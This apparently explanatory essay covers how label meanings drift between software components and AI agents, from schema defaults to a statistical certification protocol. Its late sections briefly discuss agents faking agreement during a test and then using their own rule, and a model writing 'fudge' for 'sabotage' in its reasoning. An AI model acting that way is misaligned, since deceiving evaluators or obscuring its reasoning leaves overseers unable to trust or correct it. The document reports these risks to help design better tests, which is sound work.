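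This default is easy to get wrong because Avro has one default for a missing field and another for an unknown value. In Apache Avro's *enum default value to allow deserializer to deserialize*, a developer reports that a new value caused an error despite a default. The maintainers closed the report as "Not A Bug", probably because the example puts the default on the field instead of on the list of values. Apache Avro's *Using enum with default symbol, cannot parse future value*, which is still marked open, reports that the Python library doesn't apply the default at all.

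In Protocol Buffers, the first value in an enum has the number zero and serves as the default. The guides recommend naming it "unspecified" and giving it no other meaning. The handling of unknown values depends on the Protocol Buffers version and the programming language. Some old clients read the default instead. In version 3 (proto3), programs keep the unknown number and include it if they forward the message.

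### When "severe" becomes "low"

Suppose the payment company's scoring program labels 1,000 payments a day, of which 20 are "high" risk and produce an alert. The accounts department wants to see the worst cases first, so the developers add a fourth value, "severe". The program now labels 15 payments "high" and 5 "severe". The alert program still has the old list and treats any value not on it as "low", including all five "severe" payments.

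The day's most dangerous payments go out without an alert. Alerts fall from 20 to 15, so the dashboard shows a quarter fewer risky payments. Every component has followed Avro's format rules, under which the default makes the change forward compatible. Without the default, the old consumer would report an error and a forward compatibility check would fail.

A developer could innocently choose "low" as the default. Avro requires the default to be one of the listed values, and in Protocol Buffers, someone who lists risk levels in ascending order puts "low" first, which makes it the default. A Protocol Buffers message that lost its risk label in transit would then also be read as "low".

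| How the old consumer treats "severe" | What happens to the five payments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it as "low" | They go out without an alert | Possible fraud |
| Reads it as "high" | Staff receive an alert, as before | Staff can't tell which cases are worst |
| Reads it as "unspecified" and holds the payment | They wait for a person | A new harmless value would also hold payments |
| Reports an error | The surrounding code may stop the payment or skip the check | An outage or another gap |

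Reading an unknown risk as "high" works best here, but only because the new value came from splitting "high". Reading it as "unspecified" is safer when nobody knows what the next value will be. The company could also upgrade the alert program before the scoring program starts using "severe", which is the order backward compatibility requires.

An old gateway between the two programs can also lose the original value. If it uses Avro and turns "severe" into "low", even an up-to-date alert program receives only "low". A gateway that uses version 3 of Protocol Buffers would pass "severe" through intact, even though its schema doesn't include that value.

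### A new threshold passes every check

Adding "severe" at least changes the schema. Suppose instead that the developers raise the threshold for "high" from 0.8 to 0.9 because staff complain about false alarms. Of the 20 payments a day that used to produce an alert, 12 now count as "medium". The list of permitted values is the same, so the new version is both backward and forward compatible with every earlier one.

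Writing the threshold into the schema's documentation wouldn't let Avro detect a change to it. Avro ignores documentation when it compares schemas, and removes it before computing a schema's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the schema. This is reasonable for Avro's purpose, since documentation doesn't affect how a program decodes a message. But two schemas that differ only in whether their documentation says "above 0.8" or "above 0.9" have the same fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the definitions match.

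Automatic checks can catch a change of meaning if the schema states the relevant fact in a form software can compare. Confluent's registry has an optional policy, LOGICAL, that rejects several changes the ordinary checks allow. One is a change in the number of decimal places, which would make a stored 12.34 read as 1.234. Another is a change from a date to a timestamp. The stored number 19,723 means 1 January 2024 if it counts days since the start of 1970, but about 20 seconds after midnight on 1 January 1970 if it counts milliseconds.

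The payment company could likewise store the threshold as a separate value in its schema and write its own check to compare it. This would catch the change from 0.8 to 0.9, but not a new scoring model that gives the same payments lower scores.

Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a guide for developers of programming interfaces, treats semantic compatibility as a separate requirement. Code written for an earlier version should continue to get what "most reasonable developers would expect". Developers must not change the algorithm that constructs a field's value without releasing a new version of the interface. This rule would cover the new threshold. Google concedes that the broader requirement involves judgement, and that a strict reading could forbid any change. A person has to decide whether a change is compatible, because that depends on how consumers use the label.

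### Four ways to change a meaning

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the new meaning a new name | An old consumer can't mistake the new label for the old one | Every consumer needs an update, and names multiply |
| Send a definition version with the label | A consumer or auditor can tell which rule applied | Every component has to preserve the number, and somebody has to change it when the rule changes |
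| Refuse unknown versions | A consumer doesn't act on a definition it has never seen | Work stops until the consumer's developers catch up |
| Write both labels for a time | Consumers can switch one by one | Producers do double work, and two labels may point to different actions |

The simplest protection is to give the new definition a new name. The scoring program might use "risk-above-90" for the new threshold and leave "high" unchanged. This is harder for labels that many outsiders use. Google's guidance forbids removing or renaming a field within a major version, and requires a service to keep filling the old field even when it is redundant. True-or-false labels are especially hard to extend, and Protocol Buffers' guide advises against them for anything that may later need a third state. MCP's destructiveHint, for example, cannot represent an action that only adds something but is hard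 to reverse.

A version number lets the label keep its name. The message could carry "high, definition 5", and the log would also record which threshold applied. Avro has a format that attaches a schema's fingerprint to each stored message, but the company would need to compute a separate fingerprint from the definition. The version number also has to reach the final consumer, and a free-text summary could easily shorten "high, definition 5" to "high". Even if the number arrives, it shows only which definition the producer reports using.

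Refusing unknown versions prevents a consumer from acting on a definition its team hasn't approved. But if the planner's team takes two days to approve a new definition, 2,000 payments wait, suppliers complain, and somebody may turn off the version check to clear the queue. The consumer also has to include the check before the first incompatible change arrives, because an old program that never looks at version numbers will accept definition 5 as readily as definition 4.

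Writing both labels avoids most of this disruption. The company first updates every consumer to read the new label, then has the scoring program write both, and retires the old label once no consumer uses it. The Protocol Buffers documentation recommends a similar sequence for renaming a value. While the program writes both labels, staff can also measure the effect of the change. If 12 payments a day are "high" by the old definition but not by the new one, staff can inspect those 12 before any component relies on the new threshold.

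While the old and new labels are both available, each consumer needs a written rule for which one to follow. Somebody also has to remove the old label, or it will remain available for years.

If a label lets a component skip a precaution, the best choice is probably to introduce a new name and keep the old one for a short overlap. An old planner that doesn't recognise the new name will act as if the label were absent and hold the payment. If the label calls for a precaution, as "severe" does, failing to recognise it is dangerous, so consumers must be able to recognise the new name before producers drop the old one.

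### Knight Capital's reused flag

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after giving an old software flag a new meaning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the market. Setting a flag to "yes" had once started a function called Power Peg. The developers reused this flag for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange and meant to delete the Power Peg code.

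| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Developers move the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was full, and don't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Staff install the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention "Power Peg disabled" |
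| 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and flagged orders start Power Peg on the eighth server |

Seven servers read "yes" as an instruction to use the new service, but the eighth started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

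While looking for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders still carried the flag, so these servers started Power Peg too.

A rule against reusing flags would probably have prevented this failure. If the new service had used its own flag, the 212 orders would not have triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. That server might have rejected them or handled them as ordinary orders. A separate flag would also have made it much safer to remove the new code from the other servers.

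However, the rule would not have put the new code on the eighth server or repaired the broken function there. Nor would it have fixed Knight's other weaknesses. The firm didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had no automatic limit on its total exposure that could stop new orders. Staff generally didn't review the 97 emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Another fault in the router could therefore still have caused heavy losses.

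The SEC names several measures that could have averted the events or exposed the fault: a second person checking the installation, monitoring that included the emails, and a retest in 2005. These don't include a ban on reusing flags. Such a ban would have been a simple extra protection, but a firm that trades at this speed also needs limits that work whatever a flag means.

### Changed values and changed rules

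Knight's eighth server kept an old rule after the other servers had changed. A rule change can also leave a consumer without the information it needs, even if the consumer knows the new rule. Heng distinguishes this from a change of value. If a manager withdraws her approval of an invoice, a value changes, and a payment tool can get the right answer by rereading the approval. If the company starts requiring a sanctions check for foreign suppliers, the rule changes, and the tool now needs to know the supplier's country, which it can't learn by rereading the approval.

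A check on the version of each field would detect the withdrawn approval but not the need for a new field. Heng therefore proposes recertification after every rule change:

1. Start with the fields that the checker already uses.
2. Search for two situations that look the same through those fields but allow different actions.
3. If there is such a pair, add the cheapest field that tells the two apart, and search again.
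4. When no pair remains, remove any field the checker can do without.

Heng tested this procedure in the 200 simulated purchasing projects. At first, a purchase needed only ordinary approval and enough money in the budget. Later rules added conditions. Each project had about twelve fields that a checker could use, each with an assigned cost. Over 40 steps per project, the checkers judged 40,000 possible actions, of which 11,161 were valid.

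| How the checker responded to changes | Cost, compared with using every field | Invalid actions accepted | Valid actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old rules and fields | 19.5% | 3,961 | 0 |
| Adopted the new rules, kept the old fields | 19.5% | 0 | 2,618 |
| Recertified, but didn't reread values | 28.0% | 5,244 | 5,580 |
| Switched to every field after a rule change | 75.9% | 0 | 0 |
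| Recertified and reread values | 28.0% | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why value changes and rule changes need separate treatment. A checker with the right rules and fields made more errors than either outdated checker because its values were old. Across the simulation, none of the 7,800 value changes required recertification, while all 450 rule changes did.

The simulation was small enough for a program to examine every possible situation, so the zeros in the last row follow from the design and are less informative than the cost. Recertification used far fewer fields than switching to all of them, and its cost was close to the lowest possible, 25.5%. In 50 projects, a later rule also introduced a purchasing freeze that no field recorded, and the procedure reported that it could not find a sufficient set of fields. A company should treat that report as a request for more information, not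 as permission to proceed.

The same distinction applies to labels. If staff phone Hartwell and change its account from "details-matched" to "verified", a value changes, and the planner only has to read the label again. If the analyst's team stops requiring the phone call, the rule behind "verified" changes, and somebody has to reconsider every decision that depends on that rule, even if no account's label changes that day. Heng's procedure can help with a rule change only if somebody reports it and writes the new rule in a form a program can use.

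### Model updates and edited prompts

When a language model assigns a label, the criteria it applies can change even if nobody rewrites the label's definition. For example, changing the prompt from "report anything unusual" to "report clear signs of fraud" may sharply reduce the number of "high" labels. The schema stays the same, and the developer may think they only improved the wording. Replacing the model can have the same effect, even with the same prompt.

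A provider can also change what a number means. In 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced that the new model's scores were calibrated "to reflect the likelihood of content matching the detected category". Earlier documentation had warned developers not to read the scores as probabilities. The field kept its name, `category_scores`, and its range from 0 to 1.

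Developers can reduce such surprises by choosing a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, the service accepts the dated name "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" as well as "omni-moderation-latest". Using the dated name gives developers time to compare scores before they switch. However, they miss improvements in the meantime, and may still have to switch in a hurry if the provider withdraws the old model. A fixed version also doesn't protect against an edited prompt or new examples.

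The company could compute a fingerprint from everything it controls that shapes the label, including the model's name, the prompt, the threshold and the surrounding code. The fingerprint would change automatically with every edit, whereas a person has to remember to change a version number. But if the planner rejected every unknown fingerprint, even correcting a comma in the prompt would stop payments.

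Sending two identifiers, a definition version and a fingerprint of the producer, would be better. The definition version changes when the company decides that "high" should mean something else, and a consumer may reject a version it doesn't recognize. The fingerprint changes with every edit to the producer, and when it does, the company relabels a sample of old payments and compares the results. An unchanged fingerprint doesn't guarantee that the producer behaves the same, since a provider could update the model behind an undated name without changing the fingerprint.

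An ordinary program that receives an unfamiliar label such as "severe" follows its default or reports an error, whereas a language model will probably infer from the word that "severe" is worse than "high". That inference is usually better than treating "severe" as "low". But "level 1" could mean the highest risk or the lowest, and a model may misinterpret it and continue without reporting an error. Ordinary code should therefore reject any value outside the agreed list before it reaches the model, so that a new value causes a visible failure.

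## Testing whether two components use a label the same way

A version number or fingerprint can show the payment company that a rule may have changed, but not whether two components still apply a label to the same cases. To find out, the company can give both components the same cases and compare their answers. Schoenegger and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol that certifies labels one by one and puts a statistical limit on how often two agents will contradict each other.

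### The certification protocol

Suppose the analyst and the monitor run different models, and both assign the label "high-risk" to payments. A test of that label would have five steps:

1. The company collects past payments as test events and gives each one a public identifier.
2. For each payment, each component answers whether the label applies. It can assent, dissent or stay neutral.
3. Software records every answer in a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, so an outsider can recheck the result.
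4. The software counts the payments on which both components gave a definite answer (k), and those among them on which one assented and the other dissented (c). The contradiction rate is c/k.
5. It calculates an upper bound on the true contradiction rate. The label passes if this bound is no higher than a chosen threshold and the two components gave comparable answers often enough.

From then on, the components use only certified labels for decisions they must agree on. They can still use other labels in low-stakes messages.

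"Often enough" refers to coverage, which is k divided by the number of events on which at least one component gave a definite answer. If both are neutral on 10 of 100 payments, one is neutral on 30, and both decide on 60, coverage is 60/90, or 67%. Schoenegger and colleagues required only 10% in their simulations. A label that calls for a precaution needs a much higher minimum, because an assent from the analyst and a neutral answer from the monitor don't count as a contradiction. At 10% coverage, both could give definite answers on 60 payments while the monitor stayed neutral on another 540 that the analyst considered high-risk. If the monitor sends no alert when it is neutral, the analyst's warnings about those 540 payments have no effect.

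The protocol also assumes that both components can judge whether a label applies. The planner can't, because it simply permits a payment when it reads "verified". The company would have to write down what the planner relies on, here a phone call to the supplier, and compare the analyst's answers with the phone records.

### Quine's stimulus meaning

The protocol takes its notion of meaning from the philosopher W. V. Quine. He imagined a linguist who hears the unknown word "gavagai" as a rabbit appears, and who can learn its meaning only by testing when speakers accept or reject it. Quine called the result the word's stimulus meaning. For each speaker, it consists of the range of stimulations that would prompt assent and the range that would prompt dissent (Kemp, 2022, *Observation Sentences Revisited*). Schoenegger and colleagues replace stimulations with public events and add the neutral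 answers. An engineer can then compare two models without knowing how either works inside.

Public events also avoid a problem that troubled Quine for decades, which was how two people could share a stimulus meaning. He defined a stimulation as the firing of a person's sensory receptors, and two people can't share receptors, but two agents can receive exactly the same file.

Quine also observed that people can usually tell by looking whether "rabbit" applies, but "bachelor" depends on what they already know about the man. "Verified" is like "bachelor", so an analyst that can read the phone records and a monitor that can't might follow the same definition and still contradict each other. Each test event should therefore include the records that the definition refers to. Even then, passing the test shows only that the two agree when they have the same records, and in operation they may not.

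### What 60 comparisons can establish

The upper bound comes from a formula known as the Wilson score bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here p̂ is the observed contradiction rate, c/k, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²). After 60 comparisons, the bound is 2.706/62.706, or 4.3%, so the label passes at a 5% threshold. With one contradiction in 60, the observed rate is 1.7%, but the bound is 7.1% and the label fails.

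Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is at or below the threshold with at least 95% probability. The proof treats the Wilson bound as exact, but it is an approximation. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, note that such intervals can fall well below their stated confidence. The exact bound with no contradictions is

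1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A label passes after 52 comparisons without a contradiction under the Wilson bound, and after 59 under the exact bound. Two components that contradict each other 5% of the time have a 6.9% chance of showing no contradiction in 52 comparisons, which is more than the 5% the test is meant to allow. The exact bound keeps that chance below 5% but requires seven more comparisons. The label with 60 comparisons and no contradictions passes under either bound.

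The theorem's wording is also too strong. The bound limits how often a bad label passes, but not the share of passing labels that are bad. If the company tested 100 labels with contradiction rates just above 5%, about five would pass, and all of their certificates would be wrong. Large differences are much easier to catch. At a true contradiction rate of 20%, the chance of 60 clean comparisons is about one in 650,000.

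Good labels can often fail this test. If two components follow the same rule but each misapplies it in 1% of cases, they contradict each other about 2% of the time. They would fail a test of 60 comparisons about 70% of the time, because a single contradiction is enough to fail. With 300 comparisons, they would pass about 85% of the time. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2% to 5% for safety-critical uses, but this pair would almost never pass with a 2% threshold.

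### Simulated agents

In the simulations, two agents applied six colour words to 1,000 events. The protocol used 400 events for certification and 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. Random noise made 5% of the answers neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| Difference between the agents' rules | Disagreement with all words | Disagreement with certified words | Average number of words certified |
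|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Some words differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random rules | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The reversed answers alone produce about 2% disagreement, so certification removed nearly all disagreement from other sources. But more than a third of the words failed certification even when the agents had identical rules. With random rules, 95 of 100 runs correctly certified no words, so the 1.8% figure comes from only five runs.

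Schoenegger and colleagues also simulated drift by changing one agent's rule partway through. When the agents kept their old list of certified words, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. The average was still below the 5% threshold, but the changed word probably had a contradiction rate of about 13%, assuming the agents used all the words equally often. The company should therefore check each label separately.

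Regular retesting on fresh events, which they call recertification, removed the changed word and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. (Heng's recertification after rule changes is a different procedure, which looks for missing fields.)

Agents can restore a word by renegotiating it. The agent that has given more definite answers counts as more "entrenched", the other adopts its rule, and both retake the test. This raised the number of certified words to 4.0. Schoenegger and colleagues call the procedure only a sketch. Entrenchment is a risky way to choose a rule, and the written definition is a better guide. An analyst that no longer waits for phone calls can give definite answers on more accounts than a component that does, so renegotiation could spread the looser rule.

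### When "harmful" and "escalate" fail

Schoenegger and colleagues then tried the protocol on real language models. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 150 content-moderation examples each, using different mixes of labels so that the two would develop different rules. The six labels were "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". With 120 test scenarios and a threshold of 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new scenarios, disagreement was 5.3% with all six labels and 2.6% with the two certified ones.

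The improvement is uncertain because two labels on 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons. A rate of 2.6% therefore means one or two contradictions, and one or two more would have eliminated the improvement.

The excluded labels are a bigger concern. A moderation system restricted to the certified labels could mark a post as benign, but not as harmful or as needing a person's attention. Disagreement fell partly because the agents no longer had to make these judgements, which are the ones human overseers need most. The payment system would have the same problem if it acted on "low-risk" but ignored "high-risk". When a warning label fails the test, the company should send a case to a person if either component applies the label, at least until both use it the same way.

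A failed test doesn't prove that two components disagree badly. With 120 comparisons and 95% confidence, a label with two contradictions has a bound of 4.9% and passes the 6% threshold, while one with three has a bound of 6.1% and fails. More test cases might be enough to certify "harmful".

### Single terms, pairs and honest answers

The protocol tests single terms, but Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but differ on "high-risk". A word such as "sensitive" may also mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. If only one agent makes that distinction, the test can reveal it only if the events come from both fields.

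It also tests only two agents at a time. Ten components form 45 pairs, but each component needs to answer only once per event because software can use the ledger to compare every pair afterwards. Certificates for two pairs that share a component don't guarantee the same level of agreement in the third pair. If the analyst and planner contradict each other on 5% of events, and the planner and monitor on another 5%, the analyst and monitor could contradict each other on 10%. Loop checks across many vocabularies don't measure these contradictions, because they compare only the stated links.

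The guarantee also depends on honest answers, because an agent could pretend to agree during the test and use its own rule afterwards. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues thought existing models probably couldn't do the planning this requires, but they recommended random test times and hidden test events as models improve. The company shouldn't assume models can't do this. It could instead send some real payments to both components without announcing a test, and compare their answers.

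Even honest agreement between two agents doesn't mean people understand them. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's model o3 consistently used words like "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. Two copies of a model with this habit could agree on every case and pass the test, while a person reading their messages would misunderstand them. The same goes for two components that both treat a valid account format as "verified".

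### Agreement beyond chance

A low contradiction rate can be misleading when a label is rare, because the components agree on all the cases that neither of them labels. Cohen's kappa is a cheap statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which two components agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the label at random but at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows four invented results for 1,000 payments.

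| Both apply the label | Only the analyst | Only the monitor | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 970 | 97% | −0.02 |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% | −1.00 |

In the second row, each component applies the label to 10% of payments, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

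In the third row, the two components never label the same payment, yet their contradiction rate is only 3%. The Wilson bound is 4.0%, so the protocol would certify the label at a 5% threshold. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, in which small language models labeled a medical chatbot's answers. Two models agreed 97.58% of the time on whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0.000. Nearly all of their agreement was on answers where the label did not apply. A company can catch this problem by also requiring a minimum overlap among the cases that at least one component labels.

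In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether 300 English responses to requests for things like financial advice were "safe". Pairs of judges agreed 73.8% of the time on average, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several judges, was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other models were far more lenient. On violence and other overt harms, alpha was 0.60. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the models "do not share a common definition of safety".

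They also measured whether each judge gave a response and its translation the same rating. GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent on the advice questions because it rated every response safe. They recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, even for strong models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models with reference judgements on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%. These figures imply chance agreement of 69%, which suggests that one answer was much more common than the others. The paper attributes such gaps to balanced labels, but balance lowers chance agreement, which would narrow the gap.

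Kappa is unreliable when a label is very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on one measure but slightly below zero on two others. The paper finds that such low scores are largely due to the rarity of some violations. Suppose two components each apply a label to two of the same 1,000 payments. Kappa is about zero if they have no labeled payment in common, but 0.50 if they have one. With so few cases, the company needs more examples of the rare label before it can draw a conclusion from a low kappa.

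Kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it is a missed fraud or a needless alert, and it doesn't show which component was right.

### Counting how often each label appears

The easiest check is to count labels in the logs, which requires no test cases. If two components see the same payments, and one labels a fraction a of them while the other labels a fraction b, they must disagree on at least |a − b| of the payments. A large gap therefore proves that they use the label differently. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one model judged that nearly every answer told the patient to seek medical care, while two others were stricter. The first model agreed with one of the stricter models on only 16.42% of answers, a mismatch that could have been found just by comparing how often each model applied the label.

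Counting labels can also catch a change that schema checks miss. The scoring program's new threshold, for example, cut "high" labels from 20 a day to 8, a drop that would stand out within a few days. A fall in fraud could cause the same drop, so somebody would still have to look at the cases.

Two components can use a label equally often without applying it to the same cases. In every row of the kappa table, the analyst and monitor use the label equally often. In the last row, each labels half of the payments, but they disagree on every one. Comparing only the totals would show a perfect match. A label's frequency can also stay steady while the rule for applying it changes. The dashboard's share of "verified" accounts stayed steady after the analyst stopped requiring a phone call.

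### Fixed test cases

A fixed set of cases with known answers would have caught that change if it included an account with a valid format and a matching name but no phone call. Under the written definition, that account is "not verified", and the updated analyst would have got it wrong the first time the test ran. Unlike the certification protocol, this check compares a component with the definition, so it also catches mistakes that two components share.

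*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set built from core tasks and past failures. It should run automatically after any change to the model, prompt, retrieval method or main documents. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, adds a simple measure of how far an update has changed a system's decisions:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

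Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for case x, such as answering or escalating. If 12 of 200 test payments get a different label after an update, D is 6%. The changes may be improvements, so a nonzero D is only a reason to inspect those cases. D can also be zero when behavior has changed, for example if the analyst still escalates a payment but now gives the wrong reason.

Running the same cases regularly can reveal unannounced changes. In a small manual trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change. A single failure could also result from ordinary variation between runs, so the company should run each case several times before blaming an update.

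Fixed cases can't cover situations their authors didn't foresee. If every test invoice is typed, the set won't reveal that a new model misreads scanned ones. Developers may also adjust a prompt until it passes the known cases without improving it on others. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on fresh cases too. For the payment company, these could be a few dozen recent payments that staff label by the written definition before seeing the components' answers.
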